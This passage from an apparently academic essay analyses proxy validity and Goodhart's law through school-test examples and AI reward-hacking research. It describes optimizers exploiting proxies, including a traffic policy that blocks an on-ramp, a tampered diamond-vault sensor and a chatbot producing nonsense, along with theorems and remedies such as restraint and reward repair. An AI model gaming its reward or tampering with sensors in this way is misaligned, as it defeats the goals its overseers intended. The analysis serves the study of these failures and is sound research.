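where Y is a plant's height, X₁ the water it receives, X₂ the fertilizer, and U everything else that affects its growth. The numbers a₁ and a₂ are fixed. If a₁ were 2 centimetres per litre, another litre over the season should make the plant 2 centimetres taller. The equation is no law of nature, since it will fail if someone drowns the plants, and it may not fit other plants at all. But if it correctly gives the effect of some changes in water, then within those limits it describes how the height of these plants depends on water.

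A relation can also be real while covering very few things. Woodward's example is a spring that pulls back with a force proportional to its extension. The rule breaks down if someone stretches the spring too far, heats it or cuts it. Even if no other spring obeyed the rule, it could still hold under a wide range of changes to this one. A range can therefore be narrow without being arbitrary. Woodward makes a similar point about Eric Veblen's study of a New Hampshire newspaper between 1960 and 1972. Veblen found that a shift from below-average to above-average coverage went with a 22 percent increase in the vote for the paper's candidate. The effect may well have been causal for that newspaper in that period, though nobody should expect it from every newspaper.

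Invariance has a threshold and degrees. A relation that holds under no intervention is below the threshold. Above it, one relation is more invariant than another if its domain includes all of the other's and more. A theory of how plants grow, for example, should hold wherever the equation for height does, and also where the plants have had too much water for the equation to hold. Woodward concedes that this ordering is only partial. Often neither domain contains the other, and people have to judge which changes matter more.

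The threshold by itself lets in another kind of hand-picking. According to Galileo's law of free fall, h = at², where h is the height of a drop, t the time it takes, and a is about 4.9 if the units are metres and seconds. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a deliberately perverse rival, which they call "Goodmanized":

h + (h − h₀)(h − h₁)…(h − hₙ) = at²

At each of the heights h₀ to hₙ, one of the brackets is zero, so the rival agrees with Galileo. If those heights are 10, 20 and 30 metres, then at 15 metres the extra term is 375, and the rival predicts a fall of almost nine seconds when the actual time is under two. Someone who tested only the three chosen heights would find the rival invariant. Hitchcock and Woodward compare the rival to a broken watch, which is exactly right twice a day.

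They therefore suggest that a relation should hold under every relevant intervention within some *neighbourhood* of the actual values. The watch fails this test because it is right at ten past four and wrong a minute later. The range of schools with either one or eight hours of homework fails too, because around eight hours, pupils learn less as homework increases. The test rules out scattered ranges regardless of how they are described, but it needs a scale on which some states are close together. Hours and heights have such a scale. If a school either drills its pupils on test questions or doesn't, it is less clear what its neighbourhood would be.

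How a value is reached can also matter. A gardener who pours a whole season's water on a plant on the last day won't get the height the equation predicts, even though the total is right. A range for a proxy may therefore have to specify how people reach a value, such as whether marks were earned or edited.

### Objections to the intervention test

One objection to Woodward's account is that it is circular, because it defines an intervention in causal terms. Woodward replies that the definition refers only to causal relations other than the one in question between X and Y. This is a fair answer, but it means that using the test requires a lot of knowledge about those other relations. A district testing whether extra homework raises learning has to know that the schools that added homework didn't hire better teachers at the same time.

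An anonymous referee of Woodward's paper also worried that seeing whether Y changes under an intervention on X is a good way to find out whether X causes Y, but may not be what causing Y consists in. Woodward answers that the worry would be sound if anyone had a separate account of causation, but that no one does. Validity over a range, however, already has a separate definition, which compares the values of M and G and doesn't mention interventions. It therefore seems better to treat success under intervention as evidence that a proxy will keep tracking its goal than as part of the meaning of "valid".

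Woodward's test requires a relation to survive interventions. He proposed it for explanations, and people can't apply it to proxies unchanged. A sailor who reads a barometer and never touches the needle has an excellent proxy for coming storms. If validity required the relation to survive interventions on the needle, the barometer would be invalid. So would every school test, since changing a student's mark doesn't change what the student has learned.

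Woodward distinguishes two readings of "if" statements. Suppose a museum hangs all its paintings by Sisley in room 18. A visitor can correctly reason that if a painting in room 17 were a Sisley, it would be in room 18. Woodward calls this a *passive* reading, because it concerns what one may infer. On an *active* reading, the statement is about what would happen if someone brought a Sisley into the museum and hung it in room 17, and it is false. The sailor needs only a statement that is true on the passive reading, while a government that uses inflation to steer the economy needs one that is true on the active reading.

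According to *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk, a correlation between a proxy and its target does not establish whether improving the proxy will keep improving the target as optimization pressure increases. In its account, optimization stops being useful when proposed improvements in the proxy no longer match improvements in the target.

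For the school district, the changes worth testing are therefore those teachers would make to earn a bonus. They might teach better, drill pupils on test questions or alter the marks. Scores follow learning only in the first case. The intervention test can distinguish dependence from coincidence, but the district needs to know how it will use the scores before it can choose which interventions to try.

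### Goals that splinter

All of this assumes that the goal has a value in every state. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued that goals often don't. He calls it *model splintering* when concepts that work in one model of the world break down in another. For example, chemists can treat all gases alike until they need a more exact equation, and then they have to specify whether "a litre of gas" is nitrogen, oxygen or something else. *Value splintering* occurs when a goal stops being well defined because it depends on such a concept.

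Armstrong's main illustration is an AI system that learns its goal from videos of happy people. "Make people happy" fits the videos, but so does "make videos of happy people". Once the system is powerful enough to fill the world with videos, the two goals call for different actions. A proxy that counts smiling faces on film would then track the video goal very well but the happiness goal hardly at all.

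In this case the designers know that they want happy people. The system lacks information that they have and could supply. Armstrong separates such cases from those where people have no clear preference themselves. For example, if someone bred a race of people who strongly wanted to be slaves but didn't enjoy it, most of us wouldn't have a ready answer about how to treat them.

Schools have faced a milder version of this problem. Before pocket calculators, a pupil who could get the right answer to a long division problem could also do long division by hand. Suppose a district wanted its pupils to be "good at arithmetic" and never had to say which of these two abilities it meant. Its proxy is the score on a test in which pupils may use whatever tools they normally have. The numbers are invented.

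| State of the school | Test score | Right answers in daily life | Skill without a calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calculators | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Calculators everywhere | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| Calculators and a leaked test paper | 95 | 70 | 45 |

When calculators arrive, the score rises by 20. This tracks the goal exactly if the goal is right answers, but moves in the wrong direction if the goal is unaided skill. Until the district decides which goal it means, the claim that the test is valid across the first two rows is neither true nor false. This can be stated as a rule, similar to one that some philosophers apply to vague words. A proxy is valid over a range if it tracks the goal on every acceptable reading of the goal, invalid if it does so on none of them, and otherwise neither.

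A proxy can be invalid even when the goal is unsettled. When the test paper leaks, the score goes up while both kinds of arithmetic get worse, so the test is invalid between the second and third rows whatever the district meant. The indeterminate cases also count against the argument that the two kinds of failure are one, because that argument requires G to have already had a fixed value in every bad state. In the second row, G had no fixed value from which the score could diverge.

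### Is there a true goal to find?

Steiner goes much further in *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of five forum posts, and denies that people have the "True Values" that the usual account of Goodhart's law compares a proxy with. People are physical systems, and to say what a person wants, you have to choose how to model them, including what to do when they say different things on different days. Several models can fit the facts equally well but imply different preferences for the same person.

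Steiner therefore replaces "Absolute Goodhart", in which a proxy departs from the true goal, with "Relative Goodhart", in which one reasonable model of a person's values departs from the others. In easy cases the models agree, and talking as if there were one true goal does no harm. In very strange states of the world they all start to disagree. In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner argues that the whole notion of human preferences breaks down in those states, and rejects the hope some people might have that they include a paradise only the right model would recognize. On this view, the goal also has a limited range, separate from the range over which any proxy tracks it.

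A commenter on the first post objected that Steiner had shown only that a person's values are hard to infer, not that no correct values exist. One could develop the objection by defining a person's goal as what they would want if they knew all the facts and had thought about them long enough. The goal would then have a value in every state, each proxy would either track it or not, and one of the two right-hand columns in the table would be correct, even if nobody knew which. Steiner replied that the target was mainly the naive assumption that a person has a utility function to compare the results with. The commenter found this confusing, since it still seemed to mix the claim that the assumption is wrong with the claim that it is hard to apply.

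The disagreement can affect what someone should do. Steiner gives the example of a person with ten models of their taste in food. Nine rate a meal at 2 out of 10, and the last rates it at 1,000 out of 10. If exactly one model is true, and each is equally likely to be, the expected rating is about 102 and the person should order the meal. If no model is the true one, the person can reasonably avoid meals over which the models disagree so wildly. But the two positions differ less in practice than the example suggests, because someone who believes in a hidden true goal can also be cautious, since regressional Goodhart is a reason to give the model with the extreme rating much less weight.

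The reply that the goal is determinate but unknown is clearly right about the happy people and the videos, but less convincing about the calculators. A district that thought hard about arithmetic might arrive at either reading, depending on where it started and which facts it considered first. To call one reading correct, a defender of the reply would need a reason to prefer one way of reflecting over the others, and the idea of ideal reflection doesn't provide that reason. Both sides should still accept a limit on what people claim, because nobody can check a proxy in a state until someone has discovered or decided what the goal amounts to there.

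### When the data fit two goals equally well

Researchers can measure part of this problem in image and text classifiers. A classifier may learn to recognize huskies by the snow behind them, which researchers call a *spurious correlation*. The usual fix is to find some labelled pictures of huskies without snow and give them more weight. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) studies the harder case where no such pictures exist. The spurious correlation is then *complete*, meaning that the intended concept and the accidental one are perfectly correlated in the training data and differ only in the new data where people want to use the classifier.

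We cannot tell from the training data which concept the labels were meant to teach, and more data of the same kind would not help. The classifier's output is a proxy that tracks two different goals perfectly over the checked range. This resembles Goodman's riddle, with "husky" and "snow" in place of "green" and "grue".

Daniels and colleagues train several classifiers at once rather than trying to guess the right concept. Each classifier must label the training data correctly. The method then finds the new, unlabelled examples on which the classifiers already disagree most, and trains them to disagree more confidently on those examples. Ideally, one classifier ends up recognizing huskies and another recognizing snow. A person can then label a few of the new examples to show which classifier has learned the intended concept.

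The method needs an estimate, or at least a minimum, of how often the two concepts disagree in the new data. Across six datasets with complete correlations, the version designed for disagreement in at least half of the new cases outperformed its rivals when that condition held and did poorly when it did not. A separate test used photographs of birds, with some exceptions in the training data to the link between type of bird and background. An ordinary classifier identified the bird correctly 84.7 percent of the time overall, but only 51.1 percent of the time in its worst group of pictures. The new method reached 92.8 and 70.9 percent, and its other classifier identified the background correctly 90.7 percent of the time. Daniels and colleagues used the correct test labels to decide which classifier to treat as the bird classifier, so these figures show that the method separated the two concepts,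 but not that it could identify which one people wanted.

They also tried the method on a case much closer to proxy failure, in which sensors report whether a diamond is still in a vault. The sensors are always right in the trusted data, but in the rest an agent may have tampered with them to hide a bad outcome. A classifier therefore has to separate "the diamond is there" from "the sensors report that it is there" after seeing only cases where both are true or both are false. The method came within one percentage point of the best existing technique on a standard measure of how well a method distinguishes real successes from fake ones.

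The method does not guarantee that the intended concept will be among the candidates. Daniels and colleagues warn that the classifiers may learn to disagree about an irrelevant feature while getting every training label right. Choosing among the candidates also still requires labels from outside the original range. A person can supply these for huskies and diamonds by looking, but whoever labeled the calculator cases would be deciding what the district wants, because there was no earlier answer.

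### Relative but not arbitrary

Validity seems best understood as relative to a range, but the person making the claim can't choose just any range. Suppose a district caps homework at four hours a week, lets each school choose its own amount below the cap, and claims that more homework means more learning in its schools. The claim refers to schools with up to four hours of homework. The district can identify those schools without measuring learning, and its policy fixed the range before anyone looked at the results. Within that range, a school that adds an hour does raise its learning, and there is no real dispute about what learning means. A critic who brings up exhausted pupils with ten hours of homework is describing a case the policy excludes.

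If the district removes the cap and pays schools for each hour of homework, the critic is right. The superintendent can't defend the claim by limiting it to schools below four hours, because the district is now using homework hours differently, and that changes which states its claim has to cover.

People still have to choose a criterion, and two uses of one proxy can call for ranges that overlap without either containing the other. So the forecaster and the government may never agree on whether inflation is a valid proxy for employment, even if neither is mistaken. But once they say what they want to use inflation for, each can be wrong about whether it will work.

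## The case for treating construct error separately

A proxy whose range is fixed in advance can still fail in two ways. It may fail to track the goal in that range before anyone optimizes it, which is construct error, or it may track the goal there and fail only under optimization. The argument for treating these failures separately is that construct error appears at a different time, shows up in different tests, needs a different remedy and comes from a different mistake.

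### Failure without any pressure

Optimization can't explain the failure of the mathematics test full of word problems. Its scores would still mostly reflect how well pupils read even if the district promised never to reward or punish anyone for them. The bonus did ruin the other test, whose scores had matched learning in 98 percent of schools until then.

The weak point in this argument is that construct error depends on what a proxy's users claim. For example, the publisher of the mathematics test could remove the error just by printing "for fluent readers only" on the cover.

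That is true, but a claim can be false even when a narrower one would be true. A district that uses the test to place all its pupils in classes is implicitly claiming that the test is valid for all of them, including those still learning the language, regardless of what is printed on the cover. The objection does show that construct error belongs to a proxy together with a claim, so the same test can have it in one district and not in another.

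"Before any pressure" is also hard to define. Teachers presumably wanted good results long before the bonus, and 2 percent of schools were already drilling their pupils. The schools' ordinary state may already reflect mild optimization, in which case anyone who says that a proxy worked "before" is referring to a chosen starting date rather than a time without pressure. This matters less for the word problems, because a pupil's trouble with the language isn't caused by anyone wanting high scores.

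### What an ordinary sample can reveal

A researcher could expose the faulty mathematics test cheaply by retesting 200 randomly chosen pupils individually, aloud and in their first language. A random sample would reveal much less about the test that the bonus ruined. If 2 percent of schools drill their pupils, a random sample of 50 schools has a 36 percent chance of including none of them. Even a survey of every school would find a correlation of about 0.9. To predict the problem, the researcher would have to pay the bonus in a few schools and observe the results.

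Laidlaw and colleagues prove a result that supports this argument. They compare a reward function learned from data with the true one over the states and actions that a base policy visits. If the average squared error is at most a fraction ε of the variance of the true reward, the correlation between the two is at least 1 − ε. An error of 10 percent of the variance therefore guarantees a correlation of at least 0.9. So a large enough ordinary sample can rule out construct error if correlation is the criterion and the base policy covers the claimed range, but it cannot rule out a later failure in states that the base policy never visits.

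However, whether an ordinary sample reveals a failure depends on how common the bad states are, and they can be common or rare for either kind of failure. If only 2 percent of the district's pupils were still learning the language, a sample of 50 would miss them as easily as it misses the drilled schools. Conversely, a survey of schools that set between zero and eight hours of homework would show that learning falls after five hours, so the district could see the problem with paying for homework before it started doing so.

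Tests under optimization pressure can also find both kinds of error. The method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* trains a system on the proxy, then collects judgements on whether the system or a reference policy behaves better. These judgements reveal any state that the optimizer has found and the proxy overrates, whether the proxy was also wrong about ordinary behaviour or only about the new behaviour. The argument from detection is therefore a good reason to run the test that takes less work first, but it doesn't show that there are two kinds of failure.

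### Optimize less, or replace the proxy

The argument from remedies looks more promising. If a proxy tracks the goal in ordinary states, people can keep it and stay close to those states, but if it fails even there, staying close won't help and they need another proxy.

Laidlaw and colleagues build a similar distinction into their definition of reward hacking. When a chatbot is trained on a reward function learned from human judgements, too much optimization eventually produces nonsense, which is clearly reward hacking. Training the chatbot on the true reward multiplied by −1 would also lower the true reward, but they say this is arguably not reward hacking, because the negated reward was never a good proxy. A definition should therefore separate reasonable proxies from reward functions that clearly have nothing to do with the goal.

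Requiring a positive correlation r under the base policy rules out the negated reward, which has a correlation of −1. Definition 4.2 also sets a threshold, because a chatbot that gives mediocre answers hasn't necessarily hacked anything. It counts a result as reward hacking only if it is worse than the base policy's, since a designer whose optimized system does worse than that might as well have used the base policy.

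The requirement that r be positive also appears in their main theorem, which states how much restraint is enough. It measures gains over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. It is 0 if they are the same and 1 if, for example, the new policy spends all its time in states where the base policy spent half its time, in the same proportions as before. The theorem covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the base policy sometimes visits.

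Suppose the proxy gain is 0.9 standard deviations and the divergence is 1. With r = 0.8, the square root is 0.6, and the guaranteed true gain is (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. With r = 0.3, the square root is about 0.95, which is more than the proxy gain, so the theorem guarantees no improvement and allows a loss of up to 0.18. The formula is undefined at r = 0. When r is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, so the formula gives a maximum true gain instead of a minimum. If the proxy is the negated reward, every proxy gain is an equal true loss, so no amount of optimization is safe.

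The school district is an example of the theorem if each kind of school counts as a state. The last column shows a gentler policy that makes each kind of school more or less common in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average.

| | Before the bonus | After the bonus | Gentler policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teaching, no drilling | 50% | 10% | 25% |
| Good teaching, no drilling | 48% | 30% | 71% |
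| Drilling on test questions | 2% | 60% | 4% |
| Average score | 55 | 76 | 63 |
| Average learning | 54 | 46 | 61 |
| Divergence from the first column | 0 | 17.2 | 0.26 |
| Lowest change in learning the theorem allows | – | −0.57 | +0.31 |
| Actual change in learning, in standard deviations | – | −0.55 | +0.45 |

The bonus moved so many schools into a previously rare state that the theorem allowed a fall of 0.57 standard deviations, and the actual fall was almost as large. Under the gentler policy learning rises, even though the test and its correlation of 0.9 are the same. When a policy reweights states in this way, the true gain is always r times the proxy gain. If test scores had no correlation with mathematical ability, the policy would therefore raise scores without changing ability. As the argument says, restraint helps with the first test but not the second.

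### Restraint in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested restraint in five simulated settings. They trained a policy to maximize the proxy minus a penalty that grew with the square root of the policy's divergence from a base policy. The divergence can't be computed exactly in a large environment, so they estimated it from the output of a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the figures for traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

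| Setting | What the proxy rewards | Base policy | No restraint | Best chi-squared restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed, in place of short commutes | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | Health and other aims, without the political cost of lockdowns | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Blood glucose | Low treatment costs, in place of patient health | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Chatbot | The scores of a small reward model, in place of a larger one's | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
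| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that appear watered, in place of watered ones | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

In all five settings, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. Optimizing the proxy without restraint did worse than the base policy, and optimizing it with restraint did better. In the traffic simulation, an unrestrained car stopped permanently on the on-ramp. The average speed rose because cars on the highway no longer had to let anyone merge, but the drivers behind the stopped car never got to work. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so a penalty for departing from how humans drive prevents it.

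The advice to optimize less is harder to follow than it looks from these figures. The last column shows the best penalty strength, which Laidlaw and colleagues picked by looking at the true reward. In the traffic simulation, a penalty a quarter as strong gave −54.35, hardly better than no penalty. People who can't observe the goal don't know whether their penalty is strong enough to make much difference.

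The benefit of restraint also varied widely. Training directly on the true reward, which is impossible in practice, reached −0.93 for traffic, −43.4 for glucose and −2.65 for the pandemic. Restraint therefore achieved about 85 percent of the possible improvement over the base policy in the first two settings, but only about 16 percent in the pandemic, though it did prevent the harm there.

The glucose result is a problem for the view that the two failures need different remedies. Restraint worked for a system that gives insulin to diabetics and aims to save money, because cost correlated well enough with health under the base policy, which imitates an established insulin controller. It worked even though saving money seems to be the wrong goal altogether, which would suggest replacing the proxy.

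Replacement also works on the same proxies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback* starts with proxies from the four settings other than the chatbot. The method uses comparisons with the reference policy to learn a correction, which it adds to the proxy, rather than to hold the system back. Where the proxy ranked two runs wrongly, the correction tends to lower the reward of the worse run rather than raise that of the better one. The system is then trained again on the corrected proxy, and the comparison is repeated. The preferences between runs came from the true reward with some noise added, not from people.

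Repair did at least as well as restraint in all four settings, including those where the reference policy was too poor for restraint to achieve much. Further training on the repaired proxy did no harm in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but it eventually did in the glucose simulation, so the repaired proxy there still needed some restraint. Each of the original proxies tracked the goal under ordinary behaviour but failed under optimization pressure, and people could fix the failure by optimizing less, changing the proxy, or both.

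The argument from remedies therefore holds only for proxies that don't track the goal in ordinary states, because restraint doesn't help with those. If a proxy does track the goal in ordinary states, the choice between restraint and replacement depends on how good the behaviour is in those states and how hard it is to find out what people want.

### Moving the line

A relativist can take the argument further, because the correlation in the theorem depends on the base policy. In the homework example, a district whose schools set between zero and four hours has a correlation of 0.99 between homework and learning. If it pays schools for homework until they all set ten hours, its proxy has been hacked. A neighbouring district whose schools already set between six and ten hours has a correlation of −0.99. Hours and learning are the same two functions in both districts, but by the definition of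 Laidlaw and colleagues, the second district never had a proxy to hack. Paying for homework there would be the same kind of mistake as training a chatbot on the negated reward.

Researchers also have some discretion in choosing the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues used a standard model of human driving for traffic, and a mixture of real and hand-written government strategies for the pandemic. For the tomatoes, they trained a robot on the true reward and then made it act at random a tenth of the time, to leave room for improvement. These choices are reasonable, but different ones could produce a different correlation, and perhaps a different kind of failure.

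Even with a fixed base policy, it is hard to say how low a correlation must be before a proxy counts as having been bad all along. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives a tighter guarantee, which does not divide by r:

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²)

With a proxy gain of 0.9 and a divergence of 1, as before, this guarantees a true gain of at least 0.46 at r = 0.8 and allows a loss of up to 0.15 at r = 0.3. The largest possible loss is 0.43 at r = 0.01 and 0.44 at r = −0.01, so two proxies just either side of the supposed dividing line at zero are almost equally dangerous.

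In both formulas, the guarantee is positive when r is greater than √(1 − proxy gain²/χ²), which is about 0.44 here. If the optimizer reaches a proxy gain of 1.2 with a divergence of 4, r has to be above 0.8. The correlation a proxy needs therefore depends on how far someone intends to optimize it. *Robust Optimization* reports no principled way to choose r. Its experiments used whichever of several tested values gave the best worst-case result in each setting. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

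Correlation alone doesn't determine whether restraint can help. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment in which some policy improves both the proxy and the goal, but their theorem doesn't guarantee a gain for any policy. For any correlation in the same range, they also construct an environment in which maximizing the guaranteed gain leads to the best possible policy for the goal. So a proxy with a correlation of 0.1 can be usable in one environment, even though a proxy with a correlation of 0.9 has no guaranteed improvement in another.

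Someone who defends two kinds can still point to the sign of r. When the district's gentler policy shifts schools in proportion to their scores, learning changes by r times the change in scores, so it rises if r is positive and falls if r is negative. This is a real difference in kind, but the boundary is at exactly zero, where the difference is nearly impossible to detect. With 200 schools, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.07. Telling 0.01 from −0.01 with any confidence would take tens of thousands of schools, and the district would gain only a proxy for which learning rises a hundredth as much as scores.

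Two things can still differ when the boundary between them is blurred. People avoid scalding baths even though nobody can say at what temperature a bath becomes hot. Once the district has settled on its own schools as the base, it has a correlation to preserve if the test's correlation is 0.9, and practically none if it is 0.02. These facts hold only relative to a base policy, as the relativist says, but the district can't change its schools' history by redescribing it.

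### A wrong idea or a wrong extrapolation

The remaining argument is that the two errors are mistakes about different things. A district that buys the test full of word problems is mistaken about what produces the scores, which it thinks reflect mathematics when they mostly reflect reading. A district that pays for homework knows what it is counting, but wrongly assumes that a relation it has seen between zero and four hours will continue to ten. The first district needs to find out what its test responds to, and the second needs data from schools that set more homework.

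We can often redescribe a construct error as an extrapolation error. Perhaps the test's publisher tried it on fluent readers, found that it worked, and extrapolated to other pupils. Two officials could buy the same test for the same schools, one because of the publisher's trial and the other because the questions contain numbers. The test would fail them both in the same way, so the difference between their mistakes can't lie in how it failed.

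A proxy can work even if its user is wrong about what it measures, and being right doesn't guarantee that it will work. The grain buyer who judged each farm by its neighbour's crop knew what the proxy measured, but it stopped working once the buyer settled in a district where all the farms had the same rainfall. Across the country as a whole, it would have worked just as well for someone who wrongly believed that the neighbour's crop somehow fed the farm's own.

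This argument classifies people's beliefs about proxies more than the proxies themselves. It can still help people avoid repeating an error, because it identifies the evidence that would have changed their minds. It helps less in the very common case where designers know their proxy leaves out part of what they want and use it anyway.

### Proxies that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. The world has several attributes, and a person always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point increasing one attribute reduces another. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value.

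Their example is a service that recommends content. The designer wants to maximize the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only the first two, which are easier to measure. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the service starts with 1 unit each of revenue and engagement quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. If the robot lowers diversity and well-being equally to raise revenue and engagement quality equally, the total rises to 20 when all four reach 5. But the proxy can still rise, so the robot continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.07 each and diversity and well-being are zero. The total is then about 14.1, less than at the start.

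Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this is the general pattern. If the process settles anywhere, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could lower it a little more and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. They also prove that the problem disappears if the robot must leave the omitted attributes unchanged. A proxy that gives the value of the included attributes, with the others at their starting levels, then equals the goal in every state the robot can reach. So a proxy that leaves something out can be perfect over the states in which the missing part doesn't change.

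Whether the person ends up worse off is a separate question. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition under which the loss is certain and can be arbitrarily large. The condition is roughly that nobody can keep moving the world in any one direction without running out of resources or making things too bad. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that this condition guarantees a loss only if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition also excludes any goal with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail for people with such goals too.

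Neth's example has two valued features, x and y, which might be happiness and beauty. Neither can be negative, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The goal is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. The proxy is highest when y = 0 and x ≈ 4.25, so fully optimizing it always leads to a state worth about 4.25. The best feasible state has x and y both at about 3.32 and is worth 6.64. The table assumes that the optimizer does not change y until it has no spare resources. Neth's argument does not require this assumption.

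| | Start at (2, 2) | Start at (3, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the goal at the start | 4 | 6 |
| Once x has used up the spare resources | 6 | 6.58 |
| When x is as high as possible | 4.25 | 4.25 |

Two people have the same goal and the same proxy, and they reach the same final state. The one who started at (2, 2) ends up slightly better off, while the one who started at (3, 3) ends up much worse off. Laidlaw and colleagues count a proxy as hacked if the result is worse than the starting point, so by their threshold only the second person has a hacked proxy.

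Neth replaces the earlier condition with *Actual Balance*, which requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. This holds at (3, 3), because no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but fails at (2, 2), where the start is worth only 4. When it holds, optimizing the proxy for long enough is bound to make things worse. Neth also defines the loss relative to the best feasible state. Here that loss is about 2.39 wherever one starts, so by this measure the omission causes a loss for both people.

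Leaving out y looks like a construct error rather than a later break, because x never measured beauty in any state. But before any optimization pressure, x may track x + y quite well. If x and y vary independently and by the same amount in ordinary states, x correlates with their sum at 0.71. While the optimizer is still using up spare resources, every unit of x adds exactly one unit to the goal. The proxy starts to fail when more x requires less y.

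In other ordinary states the same omission is construct error from the beginning. If y varies twice as widely as x and the two correlate at −0.9, then x correlates with x + y at −0.68. In Neth's example, a department counts publications, which leaves out their quality. The count is still a fair proxy if the department's productive researchers also write papers at least as good as everyone else's, though only until the department starts to reward high counts. But if people in the field already get high counts by publishing the same paper five times, the count is a bad proxy from the first day.

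Neth discusses the two usual remedies for this kind of proxy. One is to change the proxy as circumstances change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can reach the best feasible state if the robot trades only between the features that currently matter most and least and leaves the rest alone. Neth points out that this requires people to measure every feature at some point, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. The other remedy, which Neth calls chilling optimization, is to stop when things start getting worse. From (3, 3), someone who stopped as soon as y began to fall would keep 6.58 of a possible 6.64. They would only need to know whether the goal was rising or falling, but Neth warns that this can be hard to tell when effects are delayed or something else is also changing the world.

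Whether M omits part of G therefore depends on what the two contain, but the failure that follows depends on how the omitted part varies with the measured part in the states where people begin. To know which problem it has, a department needs to check the quality of its papers before it announces any reward for their number.

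## What a check on ordinary states reveals about optimized ones

A department that checks its papers before it starts rewarding people for how many they write can check only papers that already exist. Engineers face the same limit when they test a *reward model*, a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs and serves as the proxy in training. Whether the test lets them foresee problems depends on how large the proxy's rarest errors are and on whose outputs they test.

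### Thin tails and heavy tails

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse one of the simplest possible proxies, M = G + ξ, where the error ξ is independent of the goal G. Optimizing means keeping only the states with the highest M, such as the top 1 percent, and changes neither M nor G. Across all states, the correlation between M and G is 1/√(1 + ε²), where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the goal.

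The effect of stricter selection on the goal depends on the *tails* of the goal and error distributions, meaning how fast extreme values become rare. Normal distributions have thin tails. If goal and error are both normal, range restriction again shrinks the correlation among the selected states towards zero, but extremely slowly, and the goal keeps rising. If the goal is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution with an average of 0.1, the goal levels off at about 0.9.

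Under a *power law*, which has a heavy tail, the chance of an error greater than x shrinks only as a power of x, so enormous errors are rare but not negligible. If the goal is between 0 and 1, a very high M almost certainly comes from an enormous error, and the state's goal value hardly matters. The average goal among the selected states therefore rises at first and then falls back to the average over all states. If the goal also follows a power law, the correlation among selected states approaches 1 when the goal has the heavier tail and turns negative when the error does.

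An ordinary sample contains little information about tails. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, M and G correlate at about 0.99999 over all states, and the harm appears only once selection is stricter than roughly one state in four million. For a smaller, invented example, suppose G is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Proxy A adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 0.5. Proxy B does the same, but also overrates one state in every 10,000 by 20 points, to crudely imitate a heavy tail.

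| States kept | Average goal with proxy A | Average goal with proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Top 1% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.5 | 0 |

Proxy A correlates with the goal at 0.89 and proxy B at 0.88. A random sample of 1,000 states has a 90 percent chance of containing none of the overrated states, in which case the two proxies look identical. A researcher could fit a curve to the errors in the sample and extrapolate, but many curves with very different tails would fit the sample.

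For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the states, where ρ is the overall correlation. That is the top 48 percent if ρ is 0.9 and the top 14 percent if it is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 percent would need a correlation of 0.99995. The guide is very rough, since in the example with the four million states it would have put the limit at one state in 256.

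Proxy B was flawed before any selection, as the argument that the two failures are the same requires. But a check has to search for high-scoring states to find the flaw, as with the disc-shaped set of states.

### Errors that depend on the goal

If the errors are independent of the goal, selecting for high M cannot lower the average G below its starting value. A state with a higher G needs less upward error to reach any given M, so selection can only favour it. At worst, stronger selection loses the gains from milder selection, which does not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

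Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption of independence. If goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, this changes little. Among states with M above a high threshold m, the average goal is about

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the average goal is 0.80m if c is zero, 0.73m if c is 0.2, and 0.94m if c is −0.2. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case *benign*, because the goal keeps rising even though its correlation with the proxy goes to zero.

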